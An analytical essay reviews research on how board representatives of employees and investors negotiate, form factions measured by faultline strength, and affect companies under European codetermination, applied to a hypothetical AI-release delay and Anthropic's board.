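Toughness does the most harm when a negotiation covers several issues and the two sides have different priorities, because both can gain if each gives way on what matters less to it. In *How representatives with a dovish constituency reach higher individual and joint outcomes* (2018), Aaldering and Ten Velden compared representatives of hawks and doves in this kind of negotiation. The doves' representatives shared more information, used fewer hostile tactics and reached agreement more often. The hawks' representatives demanded more, but their individual and joint outcomes were worse.

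The 2022 paper repeated the comparison with 186 people, mostly students, who bargained in pairs over a labour contract. One represented the union and the other represented management, and both read messages from supposed constituents. When the contract allowed trades between issues, 13 pairs with hawkish constituents failed to agree, compared with 4 pairs with dovish ones. Representatives of dovish constituents also scored somewhat higher on average, partly because pairs that failed to agree received low scores.

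The same paper then paired hawks' representatives with doves' representatives, using 220 new participants. This time the hawks' side won, by 651 points to 507 when the two sides divided a fixed prize and by 764 to 576 when they could trade, though the second result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. So tough negotiators tend to do well against soft ones, even though they tend to get stuck against each other.

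The last step is therefore unreliable, because people do not always respond to a tough opponent by becoming tougher themselves. Druckman's pooled experiments suggest that people become less willing to compromise when their opponent is obviously tough, but participants in a separate simulation said that tough opponents had made them more flexible.

This gives employees an incentive to elect a hawk if the investors' directors on a board are accommodating. The investors can reason the same way, and if both sides elect hawks, they may end up with the stalemates of the first experiment.

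### When accountability helps

Gelfand and Realo offer a possible explanation for the exceptions. They argue that accountability makes people do whatever they think their audience approves of, which is not always competing. In most of the earlier experiments, run largely on white American students, it was.

In one experiment, 102 students in the United States negotiated over an advertisement in pairs, each on behalf of a teammate. In one condition, the teammate would read the negotiator's written justification, evaluate it and decide how many lottery tickets the negotiator got. In the other, the deal stayed confidential and the two teammates split the tickets equally. A questionnaire measured how much each negotiator valued interdependence with other people. Pairs who valued it more cooperated more and earned more when they were accountable to their teammates, but cooperated less and earned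 less when they were not.

In a second study, 109 American and Estonian students read about a similar negotiation, and their expectations of how cooperative it would be followed the same pattern. The evidence is somewhat limited because the first study had only 51 pairs and the second used imagined negotiations.

If Gelfand and Realo are right, the effect of accountability depends heavily on what the constituency has told its representative. Holding a director to account might make her more cooperative if staff have said clearly that they want a workable compromise. Giving her no instructions is riskier, given how Benton and Druckman's representatives behaved without them.

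Giving a constituency several directors may also make them more willing to compromise. O'Connor (1997), in *Groups and solos in context*, confirmed that people negotiating alone became competitive when they had to answer to constituents. In teams, the pressure was spread across the members, and each felt little responsibility for the result. A lone employees' director may therefore feel more pressure to perform for the employees than each of three would, although three can also form a bloc.

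### What happens when like-minded members meet first

Group polarisation is the tendency of people who already lean one way to lean further that way after discussing the matter together. Suppose three employee directors would accept delays of up to one, two and three months respectively, while the rest of the board wants six. After discussing it among themselves for an hour, all three might arrive at the board meeting unwilling to accept more than one month.

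Psychologists have two standard explanations. One is persuasive-arguments theory, according to which people shift their positions because of the arguments they hear. In a like-minded group most arguments point the same way, so each member hears new reasons for the view they already held and few reasons against it. The director who would have accepted three months learns about two more teams that would lose people, but nothing new about the test results.

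Social comparison theory holds that people change their positions because of how they want to look. Each member wants to be at least as committed as the others to the values the group admires. When the director who would accept three months learns that a colleague would accept only one, that director starts to feel like the weak one and adjusts.

Both processes can operate at once, but they call for different remedies. A briefing on the other side of the case can help a group that has heard mostly one side's arguments. When members are worried about how they look, letting them write down their positions privately before anyone speaks will help more than a briefing.

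In some countries, employee directors meet separately before board meetings, and the theory predicts that this will harden their positions. The same could happen among Anthropic's seven founders when they decide how to cast their joint vote. Druckman's figure of .39 for preparing a strategy is consistent with this, but his experiments compared preparing a strategy with studying the issues, which participants sometimes also did in groups. The harm may therefore come more from preparing a strategy at these meetings than from meeting separately.

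Discussion may even lead a moderate group to take a harder line if it has an opponent. Wildschut and colleagues cite an experiment by Morgan and Tindale (2002), in which members of three-person groups first made their own choices in a prisoner's dilemma and then agreed on a choice for the group. Groups competed 91% of the time when two of the three members had wanted to compete, but cooperated only 48% of the time when two had wanted to cooperate. In the mostly cooperative groups, the single competitive member often won the other two over, much as the hawkish minorities did with their representatives, whereas ordinary polarisation would have made these groups more cooperative.

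The best-known reply to fears about polarisation comes from the political scientist James Fishkin and his deliberative polls. Organisers recruit a random sample of the public, give everyone balanced briefing papers and divide them into mixed small groups with moderators. Participants also question experts who disagree with one another, and they answer the same survey before and after. These groups did not polarise consistently, so discussion evidently does not always drive people to extremes. The two theories suggest that it did not here because participants heard arguments from several sides and had no single group view to live up to.

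A full board, like a deliberative poll, has mixed members, but the two often have little else in common. Management usually writes the board papers, and the chair who runs the discussion normally has a vote and an opinion. People in a deliberative poll also speak only for themselves and don't have to explain a change of mind to a constituency, so the polls are better evidence about discussion in mixed groups than about how representatives behave.

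### From the laboratory to the boardroom

None of the participants in these experiments were company directors. They were mostly students playing for course credit, lottery tickets or small sums, and most sessions lasted no more than two hours. Several tasks rewarded trading between issues rather than just dividing a fixed prize, but in most cases two people either reached a deal or got little or nothing.

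If one employee director on a board of nine refuses to compromise, the other eight can outvote her, and the staff mainly lose whatever she could have won for them by compromising. Her refusal harms the board more when her vote decides the outcome, as one director's vote could at Anthropic.

Directors also work together for years, which should make them more careful with one another, but the laboratory evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. When representatives negotiated with each other in the 2022 paper, telling them that they would negotiate again with the same partner made no detectable difference, though the next negotiation was only one more task in the same session. In a third experiment, with 284 people online, mentioning future business with the other company reduced counteroffers by about $190,000. Years of working together could easily have a larger effect than either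 of these prompts, but could also lead directors to dislike each other.

These experiments include no equivalent of a director's legal duty to serve the whole company. On Gelfand and Realo's account, that duty could matter a good deal because it gives a director a second audience with a different standard. A director elected by staff can truthfully tell them that the law did not allow her simply to vote as they wished. But the staff, not the courts, decide whether she keeps her seat, so the duty probably does more to help her justify a compromise than to deter her from refusing one.

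The biggest difference between boards and these experiments is that boards often have to establish facts. Many of the experimenters gave negotiators a table showing exactly what each outcome was worth, so they had no facts to establish. Directors deciding whether to delay a release must first judge how bad the test results are. The employees' director may well have no constituency position to defend on that question. Even in the laboratory, studying the issues made negotiators more flexible than planning a strategy did. Weighing the risk against jobs, however, looks much more like bargaining.

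Laboratory experiments do not necessarily exaggerate how much answering to a constituency affects compromise on boards, where several conditions act together. Druckman ran a simulated conference on industrial emissions with scientists and with diplomats, and changed many conditions at once, such as their role, preparation and media coverage. The combined effect on yielding was .59, almost double the average of .31 for conditions tested one at a time. But the participants did not rate being the main representative as an important reason for their decisions, and gave more weight to media coverage and to preparing strategies.

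The effect therefore probably runs in the same direction on boards, but .24 is not very useful as an estimate of its size there. It should be strongest for a director who is up for re-election soon, has a few outspoken and respected hardliners among her voters, and has already promised them a position on redundancies. The same director could be open-minded an hour later, when the board discusses whether the safety tests were sound.

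## When do representative seats split a board into factions?

Whether a board splits between employees' directors and investors' directors seems to depend largely on what else separates the two groups. Suppose the employees' directors are also the youngest members and the only engineers. Age and profession then divide the board the same way representation does. If two of the investors' directors are young engineers too, most members have something in common with somebody on the other side.

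Organisational researchers call a potential dividing line in a group a faultline. The management scholars Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan introduced the idea in 1998, and it offered a way to explain contradictory findings about diverse groups. A faultline is strong when several differences split the group into the same subgroups, and weak when each difference splits it differently.

The theory assumes that people sort themselves and others into categories, trust their own category more, and prefer to work with people who resemble them. Suppose a board is about to vote on whether to delay a model by six months. The two directors who represent employees, both engineers in their thirties, talk to each other before the meeting. The investors' directors, all financiers of about sixty, do the same. When one of the engineers questions the test results, the financiers may take it as the employees' side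 making its case and pay less attention to what she has noticed.

A strong faultline might even create disagreement between camps where there was none at the start. *Why do faultlines matter?* (2007) describes a computer model in which simulated team members influence one another, reject some of one another's views, are drawn to people like themselves and dislike people who differ. In the model, strong faultlines could reduce consensus even when members' opinions were initially unrelated to their demographic attributes. On a real board, directors whose views on the delay were at first more or less unrelated to their constituencies would later split along constituency lines. The model shows only that these behaviours are enough to produce such a split, not how often it happens on boards.

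### How to measure a faultline

One widely used measure, Fau, comes from a 2003 paper by Thatcher, Jehn and Zanutto. It is the share of the total variation in members' attributes that a split into two subgroups can account for.

For this calculation, an analyst scores every board member on each attribute and adds up the squared distances between members' scores and the board's averages to get the total variation. The analyst then divides the board into two subgroups, replaces each member's scores with their subgroup's averages, and adds up the squared distances from the board's averages again to get the variation between the subgroups. The analyst divides this second sum by the total, does the same for every other possible division, and keeps the largest result. A board of *n* people has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 possible divisions, so four people can divide in 7 ways and eight people in 127.

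Two hypothetical boards each have four members, two elected by employees and two by investors. On each board, two members are under 40.

| Member | Aligned board | Crossed board |
|---|---|---|
| A | Employees' director, under 40 | Employees' director, under 40 |
| B | Employees' director, under 40 | Employees' director, 40 or over |
| C | Investors' director, 40 or over | Investors' director, under 40 |
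| D | Investors' director, 40 or over | Investors' director, 40 or over |

Each of the two attributes is scored 1 or 0 and averages 0.5 on either board, so every score differs from the average by 0.5, and the squared difference is 0.25. Each board has four members with two scores each, so its total variation is the sum of eight squared differences, which is 2.

Dividing the aligned board into A and B against C and D puts identical members in each pair, so replacing their scores with the pair's averages changes nothing. The variation between the subgroups therefore equals the total variation of 2, and Fau is 2 ÷ 2 = 1.

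The same division of the crossed board separates the employees' directors from the investors' directors, so it accounts for all the variation in who elected them. It accounts for none of the variation in age, because each pair now has one younger and one older member and therefore the same average on age. This gives 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. Dividing the board by age also gives 0.5, pairing A with D and B with C gives 0, and separating any one member from the other three gives a third. Fau is the largest of these values, 0.5.

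An ordinary measure of diversity would score these boards the same, since half of each board's members are employees' directors and half are under 40. But on the crossed board, B can find an ally her own age among the investors' directors.

A major weakness of Fau here is that its largest value need not come from the split between the represented groups. Suppose gender is added as a third attribute on the crossed board, and the two members under 40 are women and the other two are men. Dividing the board by age now also divides it by gender, which accounts for two of the three attributes, so Fau rises to 0.67. Dividing it between employees' and investors' directors accounts for only one, or 0.33. A researcher would record a fairly strong faultline on this board, even though it is unrelated to which group each director represents.

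### Seventy-nine social enterprises in Flanders

*When Stakeholder Representation Leads to Faultlines* (Crucke and Knockaert, 2016) is the most direct study of stakeholder seats and faultlines. It examined Belgian companies that employ people who have trouble finding work, for example because of a disability, and sell what they produce. Like the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), these companies' boards have to balance a social purpose against commercial needs, such as when they decide how much to spend on training and counselling and how much on improving products.

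These boards usually have no dominant stakeholder. Crucke and Knockaert sorted board members into four categories: representatives of employees, representatives of customers and the market, representatives of local or regional government, and everyone else, such as academics. They calculated Fau from members' categories, genders and ages, with ages grouped into three bands. They then asked chief executives and board members to rate their boards on seven-point scales, and analysed 344 completed surveys from 79 enterprises. The average board had about nine members.

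Respondents rated how well the board performed what researchers call its service role, which includes giving advice, helping to make strategy and connecting the company with outsiders. Boards with stronger faultlines had lower ratings (B = −1.360). This means that a board with a Fau of 1 is predicted to have a rating 1.36 points lower than a board with a Fau of 0, with other measured features held constant. The difference in Fau between the crossed and aligned four-person boards is half as large, so the predicted rating is about 0.7 points lower for the aligned board.

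Real boards differ less than that. Fau averaged 0.50 in the sample, with a standard deviation of 0.17, so a fairly typical difference in Fau between two boards was associated with a modest difference of about 0.23 points on a rating that averaged 5.09.

Boards with stronger faultlines also reported more task conflict (B = 0.727), and boards with more task conflict had lower service ratings (B = −0.487). Multiplying these coefficients gives about −0.35, so task conflict accounts for roughly a quarter of the total association between faultlines and service performance. The rest must have another explanation. Members on opposite sides of a faultline may tell each other less, or they may dislike each other. Crucke and Knockaert did not measure relationship conflict, so their results cannot show which explanation is right.

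The simple correlations are weaker than these coefficients suggest. Faultline strength correlated at −0.16 with service performance and 0.21 with task conflict, and neither correlation was statistically significant at the usual threshold. The clearer results appeared after Crucke and Knockaert adjusted for board size, how often the board met, how mixed its members were, and the age and size of the company. Adjusting for the mix of members makes sense because it in effect compares aligned boards with crossed ones. But with only 79 boards, different adjustments could well have changed the result.

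The link between faultline strength and task conflict was weaker on boards whose members agreed more about the organisation's goals. The coefficients imply a slope of about 2.2 on boards where agreement was one standard deviation below the average, and practically zero where it was one standard deviation above.

This finding is weaker than it looks because the questions behind it overlap. Crucke and Knockaert measured shared goals by asking whether everyone on the board was in total agreement about the organisation's vision, and measured conflict by asking whether the board often disagreed about how to pursue the firm's goal. Somebody who says yes to the first question will rarely say yes to the second. Shared goals may still be useful in board design, but a board cannot create them just by writing a mission statement.

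Crucke and Knockaert also expected conflict to do less damage when one subgroup was clearly larger, because the larger subgroup could settle the argument, and more damage when the two were about equal. They found no significant difference, and if anything the estimate pointed the other way. They suggest that size may matter only when members notice it or when the larger subgroup has more power. So the study gives no reason to think that a board split four to three, like Anthropic's, will handle disagreements worse than one split six to one.

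### What the Flemish boards leave open

All the surveys date from 2014, so they can't show whether the faultlines came before the conflict. They may have, but the conflict could also have strengthened the faultlines. A company in the middle of a dispute might give each side another seat, and each side might pick someone who resembles its existing members.

Stakeholder group is also only one of three attributes in the calculation, so the strongest faultline may follow age and gender instead, as the four-person boards showed. Crucke and Knockaert do not report how many of their faultlines separated stakeholder groups. They also did not need to know who had chosen each director. They counted a care home manager as speaking for disabled workers whether or not any disabled workers had elected her. The study therefore measures members' affiliations better than their accountability, and accountability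 was what made negotiators tougher in the laboratory.

The boards also had little conflict. Task conflict averaged 1.70 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the highest score for any board was 2.94, which is still on the "disagree" side of the scale. Because Crucke and Knockaert only compared boards with low levels of conflict, their results are weak evidence about a board whose members are trying to remove one another.

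The public-interest directors of an AI developer matter at least as much for their ability to question management and refuse a release as for their advice and connections. A faultline might make a board worse at advising the chief executive but make some of its members more willing to challenge him. This study cannot detect such an effect because it did not measure how well boards controlled management.

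### When the factions come with the seats

On a board with designated seats, the most likely dividing line is between the groups that members represent, so researchers don't need an algorithm to find it. In *Factional Groups*, Li and Hambrick (2005) study groups whose members knowingly represent a small number of outside bodies, often just two. Examples include teams that combine two merging companies and the management teams of joint ventures, in which two companies share a business. The division exists before the group first meets, but researchers still need to measure how far members' other attributes reinforce it.

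Li and Hambrick predicted that large demographic differences between the factions would lead to task and personal conflict, that the members would then stop working as a team, and that performance would suffer. The data in *Factional groups*, collected in two waves from 71 joint venture management groups, strongly supported this sequence. The two waves provide somewhat better evidence of what came first than the Flemish study does, but they cannot rule out that something else caused both the differences and the conflict.

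*Three's a Crowd?*, from Smith School of Business, summarises a study of 248 joint ventures in China with three or more partners. Subgroups were more likely to form when the partners' national backgrounds were unbalanced, and ventures with subgroups were more likely to break up. Adding a third constituency to a board with two therefore does not necessarily reduce the conflict between them, because two of the three can side against the third. Partners in a joint venture can leave, however, whereas an AI developer's employees and the public have to live with whatever the board decides.

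The boards of Dutch pension funds are closer to a board with employee seats. They include representatives of employers and of the people who pay into the fund or draw a pension from it. Employers want to keep their contributions down, and the other side wants higher pensions. In *A Tale of Two Factions*, Veltrop, Hermes and colleagues (2012) analysed survey responses from 313 members of these boards. They took the division between the two sides as given, rather than searching for the strongest division, and measured how closely it matched differences in age and gender.

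Veltrop and colleagues also corrected a second weakness of Fau, which ignores how far apart the two sides are. If all the employers' representatives are 51 and all the other members are 50, the division accounts for all the variation in age, although nobody would notice a difference of one year. They therefore combined the share of variation with the distance between the two sides, so that men in their sixties facing women in their thirties count as further apart than men in their forties facing the same women.

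Where age and gender reinforced the division, members were more likely to report that their board broke into subgroups and that colleagues pushed their own points through. Both standardised coefficients were 0.18, so a board one standard deviation higher on faultline strength scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on these questions. The evidence that members cooperated less was marginal. Members who saw subgroups were also much more likely to describe competitive behaviour (0.51), but because the same people answered both sets of questions, part of that link may reflect how they felt about the board in general.

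Most members of each of these boards represented one of two sides with opposed financial interests. Yet their agreement with statements that the board split into subgroups averaged only 2.37 out of 7, and cooperative behaviour averaged 5.26 against 3.12 for competitive behaviour. Members may have described their own boards too favourably, and only 26% of those who received the questionnaire returned it. Even so, these averages are fairly good evidence that representative seats alone do not usually lead members to see their board as split.

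Veltrop and colleagues studied only boards that had representatives, so they could not compare these with boards that had none. Their findings are therefore not evidence that representative seats are harmless.

### From a potential line to a real one

Lau and Murnighan argued that a faultline can lie dormant until something activates it. For example, a proposal to cut 300 jobs might activate one on a board that had worked together happily for years. The pension results fit this idea, since faultlines had no significant link with competitive behaviour once the researchers accounted for whether members perceived subgroups.

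*A Tale of Two Factions* (Veltrop, Hermes and colleagues, 2015), a larger version of the study, linked perceived subgroups to lower ratings of the board's effectiveness and lower investment returns at 318 funds. The returns are valuable evidence because they do not depend on what board members think of each other. But poor returns might also lead members to perceive subgroups, since each side can blame the other after a bad year in the markets.

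Faultline strength was linked to perceived subgroups mainly on boards that seldom discussed how well they were working and how members communicated. The link was 0.42 on those boards and close to zero (0.03) on boards that often had such discussions. Veltrop and colleagues think these discussions encourage members to judge one another on more than obvious differences. Boards whose members already get on may also find it easier to talk about how they work.

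Differences between board members can align without anyone intending it. Only 9% of the members were women, and the University of Groningen (2012) reported that the women were younger on average than the men. If only the employees' side recruits more women, it will probably become younger too, so the two sides will differ in both gender and age.

Age may affect what board members want as well as how they see one another. *The impact of trustees' age and representation on strategic asset allocations* (2020) finds that Dutch corporate pension funds with older boards planned to put 7 percentage points less into shares, while funds with more employer representatives put more into them. These tendencies partly offset each other if the employers' representatives are also the older members, but push the two sides apart if they are the younger ones. Some of what looks like prejudice between factions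 may therefore be real disagreement about investments.

### Different knowledge or different aims

Seats for different groups are supposed to make a board better informed. Harrison and Klein, two management researchers, distinguish diversity as variety, where members know different things, from diversity as separation, where they hold different positions on the same question. Variety should improve decisions, and separation tends to reduce cohesion.

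The same director can add both variety and separation. An employees' director adds variety if she knows that a team skipped some of its safety tests. She adds separation if her colleagues support a delay and she opposes it because it would eliminate 300 jobs. If the board relies on her seat for that knowledge, it also gets her position on the delay.

Differences in knowledge can also divide a board, but the results are less predictable. In *Knowledge management in boards of directors*, Vandebeek, Voordeckers and colleagues studied 106 listed companies and calculated faultlines from attributes that reflect what directors know, such as education and tenure. Companies performed worse when these faultlines were moderate than when they were weak or strong.

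Vandebeek and colleagues attribute the recovery at the strong end to how easily directors can find and share knowledge. When two long-serving lawyers clearly form a subgroup, everyone knows whom to ask about an old lawsuit, and the lawyers can back each other up. When the same knowledge is scattered across vaguely defined subgroups, directors don't know where to look and don't feel safe enough to speak. The explanation is plausible, but the study links board composition with company performance and does not observe directors sharing knowledge. It also assumes that directors share the aim of creating value for the company. Directors who disagree about how many jobs to give up for a safer release might know who has the information and still not trust it.

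A board may be able to get some of stakeholder representatives' knowledge without giving them seats. *Stakeholder Knowledge and Behavioral Integration in Boards of Social Enterprises* draws on a 2014 survey of the chief executives of 182 Flemish companies and cooperatives. Boards whose members knew important customers, suppliers and lenders gave more advice and took more part in strategy (0.433), and the link was stronger when directors shared their views and experience openly. But the knowledge questions measured how well directors knew these groups rather than whether they represented them, so a retired sales manager with good contacts who answers to no constituency would get full marks. None of those questions covered staff, which may be the main thing an employees' director knows about.

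### Does task conflict harm a group?

If representatives bring different aims to the board, they will disagree about what it should do. Researchers have not agreed on whether this kind of disagreement, called task conflict, makes groups perform worse. Crucke and Knockaert cite four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) and O'Neill and colleagues (2013) found that groups with more task conflict performed worse. De Wit and colleagues (2012) found no relationship, and DeChurch and colleagues (2013) found that groups with more task conflict performed better.

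Members' vested interests may explain why these results differ. De Dreu argued in 2008 that task conflict does harm in groups whose members have such interests. Board members can treat an objection to the safety tests as information if the colleague who raises it has nothing at stake. But if upholding her objection would also save the jobs of the people who elected her, they have to question her motives, and she has to wonder whether they will believe her. The board then spends time on manoeuvring that it should spend on the tests.

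The results from the Flemish boards fit that argument, as do two earlier studies of corporate boards that linked task conflict with less advice and less work on strategy. But Crucke and Knockaert assumed that members had vested interests without measuring them. Healthy disagreement is also hard to detect with their questions, because they asked about "frequent" conflicts, a "great deal" of disagreement and "major" differences of opinion, and few people would describe a useful argument that way. A board that discussed a difficult release for three hours and reached a better decision might score low on this conflict scale.

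Directors probably need to disagree about substance and still hold together as a group, as *How boards manage the tension between cognitive conflict and cohesiveness* (2023) maintains. Hambrick, Li and colleagues (2001) argue that differences between the coalitions in a joint venture can feed healthy debate, but that large differences tend to create personal conflict and push disagreement beyond the useful range. The personal and substantive conflicts then feed each other, and the managers stop working as a team. On this view, representation can produce a split vote about a delay without doing harm, but it becomes dangerous once directors expect the same split on the next item, whatever it is.

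### When a faction is useful, and when there isn't one

Most of this research judges faultlines by their effects on the whole board or company, but the constituencies may see them differently. In *Board Faultlines and Resource Allocation*, Vandebeek and Struyfs (2025) measured the share of training budgets that went to women at Belgian listed companies from 2009 to 2019. The share was higher where gender and age divided the board along the same line, with the women directors close in age to one another and different in age from the men. Vandebeek and Struyfs argue that these women can act as a bloc and get more from colleagues who would outrank them individually.

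That is roughly what many supporters of employee seats hope for. A cohesive group of employees' directors might win better severance pay in return for accepting the delay, whereas three employees' directors with nothing else in common might not. The study links the make-up of boards with budgets, so it does not show that the directors acted together. But it suggests that weakening a faultline could disadvantage the group that depends on it, even if the board as a whole becomes more pleasant.

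Many proposals would give employees only one seat, and one person can hardly form a faction. For this reason, Veltrop and colleagues excluded boards on which either side had a single member. But the other directors may ignore a lone representative. Vlerick Business School's *Diverse boards with misaligned skills hurt business performance* describes a study of 262 large American companies between 2002 and 2015 by Esha Mendiratta and Sabina Tasheva Nielsen. They conclude that directors who belong to a demographic minority and also have a different professional background from the majority are less likely to be heard. A young engineer elected by staff to a board of older financiers would fit that description, and the board might look united because the others ignored her.

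### The faultline on Anthropic's board

A rough calculation for Anthropic shows how much depends on the choice of attributes. It covers the six known directors and assumes that Yasmin Razavi holds one of the trust's seats. If the only attributes are gender and who elects each director, Fau is 0.53. Separating the Amodeis from the trust's four directors gives that value, and so does separating the women from the men.

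The Amodeis are also the only two company executives among the six. Adding that attribute raises Fau to 0.69, and the strongest line now clearly runs between them and the trust's directors. By these attributes, the board looks like a factional group of the kind Li and Hambrick describe, in which a second difference reinforces the one that came with the seats.

Razavi served on the board with the Amodeis before the trust's other three directors joined. If the calculation also includes whether a director joined before 2025, Fau falls slightly, to 0.64, and two lines tie for the strongest. One separates the Amodeis from everyone else, and the other separates the Amodeis and Razavi from the three newer directors.

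None of this predicts how anyone will vote, and comparing other attributes would give different numbers. But the trust needs Razavi's vote for a majority on a full board, and of its directors, Razavi has the most in common with the other side. That overlap makes the board less likely to split cleanly between the two sides. It also means the trust could not be sure of four votes if the board did split.

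## What happens when employees elect some of the directors?

In much of Europe, employees have a legal right to elect some of their company's directors, an arrangement known as codetermination. Economists have found that it has fairly small effects on pay, investment and productivity, and that the effects they can detect are mostly positive. They know less about how it affects board meetings. Open conflict in meetings may be rare partly because the two sides settle their differences elsewhere, or because managers make the decisions beforehand.

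### How the German system works

A large German company has a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints the managers, sets their pay, monitors them and can dismiss them. Employees elect some members of the supervisory board but none of the management board, so they get a say in who runs the company and in its biggest decisions, but not in its daily business. Under the Government Commission's *German Corporate Governance Code* (2012), the company's articles or the supervisory board specify which transactions need the supervisory board's approval. The supervisory board of a German AI developer could probably include the release of a major model.

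Employees elect one third of the supervisory board at companies with 500 to 2,000 employees and half at larger ones (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*). Coal and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees have had a stricter form of parity since 1951.

For the larger companies, the *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) sets the size of the supervisory board at 12, 16 or 20 members, depending on the number of employees. FAU's law lectures, *Aktien- und GmbH-Recht* (2026), give the same sizes. On a board of 12, shareholders choose six members and employees choose the other six. Four of the employee representatives must work for the company, including one senior manager, and the other two represent trade unions.

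At companies with up to 8,000 employees, the staff normally vote directly. At larger companies, they normally choose electors, about one for every 90 voters, who then elect the board members. Unions nominate the candidates for the union seats, but the staff or their electors vote on them.

These members are hard to remove early. Three quarters of the eligible employees (or the union, for a union seat) must petition for removal, and then three quarters of the votes cast must support it. In Delaware, by contrast, the holders of a class of stock can generally remove their director whenever they like. The German Act also forbids companies to hold back the careers of employees who serve on the board, and under the coal and steel law, *MontanMitbestG*, board members are not bound by instructions. An employees' representative who votes for an unpopular six-month delay to a new model is therefore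 fairly safe from both staff and managers until the next election. If negotiators in laboratory experiments get tougher because they expect their constituents to judge them, these rules should weaken that effect on boards.

### How shareholders keep the last word

Employees can elect half the directors and still have less than half the power. Suppose a 12-member board splits six to six on a plan that would eliminate 300 jobs. If a second vote on the same question also ties, the chair gets an extra vote, and a chair who supports the plan can pass it seven to six.

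The chair is nearly always on the shareholders' side. The board first tries to elect a chair and a deputy by a two-thirds majority of its full membership. If that fails, the shareholders' members choose the chair and the employees' members choose the deputy, who has no extra vote.

Shareholders therefore win whenever their six members vote together. But if one sides with the employees, the plan fails seven to five. Employees with a third of the seats are much weaker, because on a board of 12 they would have four members and would need three of the shareholders' eight for a majority.

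Appointing or dismissing top managers takes longer. The first vote requires two thirds of the members, so on a board of 12 the shareholders' side needs at least two of the employees' representatives. If the vote fails, a committee with two members from each side has a month to propose a solution. The board then votes again, by simple majority, and the chair can use the extra vote only if that second vote fails too. The shareholders' side can still impose its choice, but only after spending some time looking for one that employees will accept.

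### What happened when Germany abolished the seats

In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that employees with power over a company would start "eating it up". They expected employees to use their influence to claim more of the returns on new investment. Investors would see this coming and put in less money, which would eventually hurt wages too. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

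The effect of employee directors is hard to test by comparing companies with and without them, because the two kinds of company differ in many other ways. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) uses a change in German law to address this problem. Until August 1994, German stock corporations of any size had to give employees a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, with a few exceptions. Parliament then abolished the requirement for corporations registered from 10 August 1994 onwards, unless they had more than 500 employees. Older corporations had to keep their employee directors. The cutoff was a last-minute political compromise, so companies had little chance to time their registration around it.

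Jäger and colleagues compared corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after. The older corporations might also differ because of their age, so the researchers measured the same gap among limited liability companies, whose rules did not change, and subtracted it.

Employee directors made no detectable difference to wages. After the researchers adjusted for the workforce's age and education, the estimated effect was −0.4%, with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. When they also accounted for permanent differences between workers, they could rule out a rise of more than about 4% in their simplest comparison. Pay inequality within companies and the share of income that went to employees did not change noticeably either.

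If anything, investment went up. Companies with employee directors had an estimated 55% to 80% more fixed assets per worker, which seems too large to take literally. The margins of error are so wide that the true effect could be close to zero. But these results are hard to reconcile with the substantial fall that Jensen and Meckling predicted.

Most of these companies were small, and fewer than 7% of the corporations founded after the reform ever reached 500 employees. The data also excluded dividends and share prices, so the study cannot establish whether shareholders thought their companies were worth less with employees on the board.

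### Finland and Norway

In 1991, Finland introduced a less strict form of employee representation for companies with at least 150 employees. Managers and staff could negotiate any arrangement. If they failed to agree, employees could claim 20% of the seats on the board of directors, the supervisory board or the management team, whichever the company chose.

Most Finnish companies chose arrangements with little formal power. In a 1992 survey of 300 companies, 70% of those with employee representatives had put them on the management team, where fewer than 2% of representatives could vote. Finland is therefore mainly a test of letting employees hear and join top-level discussions, rather than of giving them voting power.

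In *Voice at Work*, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024) compared how companies with at least 150 employees in 1988, before the law, changed afterwards relative to smaller ones. Labour productivity rose by about 7% more at the larger companies, though the margin of error runs from less than 1% to nearly 14%. The yearly rate at which their employees lost their jobs and ended up out of work fell by about two percentage points, or 14%. Wages may have risen slightly, and profit margins did not change.

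The effect on jobs could be smaller in normal times, even though Harju and colleagues controlled for differences between industries and got similar results with companies closer to the threshold. Finland had a severe recession in the early 1990s, and unemployment rose from 3.5% to about 16.5%, so employee representatives may have had unusually many redundancies to talk managers out of.

Norway is a better guide to a company like Anthropic in one respect, because its companies have a single board, as American ones do. Employee directors sit on that board with the same rights as the other directors. At companies with 30 to 50 staff, employees can demand one director. At companies with 50 to 200, they can demand at least two directors and up to a third of the board. Above 200, employee representation is normally compulsory.

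*Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) tracks Norwegians who changed jobs. Moving to a company with employee directors raised their pay by about 4% compared with colleagues who left the same employer for a company without them. The overall gap in hourly pay between workers at the two kinds of company is about 16%, which is a misleading measure of the benefit. Pay was also steadier at companies with employee directors. When a company's value added (its revenue minus the cost of its inputs) fell by 10%, wages fell by 0.2% at these companies and by 0.9% at the others.

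These advantages disappeared once the researchers accounted for company size and union membership. Large, unionised companies pay better and are also more likely to have employee directors. Two further tests gave similar results. At the threshold of 30 employees, the share of companies with employee directors jumps, but wages do not. And when companies adopted employee directors for the first time, their existing staff got no noticeable pay rise in the following years.

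Jäger, Noy and Schoefer reviewed the available studies in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022) and concluded that codetermination has either no effect or small positive effects on companies and workers. They also looked at whole countries before and after reforms, and found no effect on economic growth or on the quality of relations between employers and staff. However, national figures are a crude measure, and they acknowledge that these estimates have wide margins of error.

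Jäger and Schoefer report that a 2025 study by Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke found similar results at large French companies, which had to introduce employee directors in 2015. French labour relations are much more hostile than German or Finnish ones, so codetermination may work even where employers and unions don't already get on.

### Does parity make more difference?

In most of these studies, employees held a minority of the seats. Gorton and Schmid (2004) compared German companies on either side of the 2,000-employee threshold, above which employees hold half the supervisory board seats instead of a third. Blandhol and colleagues report that employee representation had no significant effect on average wages.

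Other studies of greater employee power have found more of an effect. According to Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, Jan Svejnar estimated in 1981 that full parity in coal, iron and steel had raised wages by 6%, and a 1993 study by FitzRoy and Kraft found that the 1976 Act had small effects on labour costs. Harju and colleagues cite work by Kim, Maug and Schneider (2018) suggesting that German employee representatives reduce dismissals.

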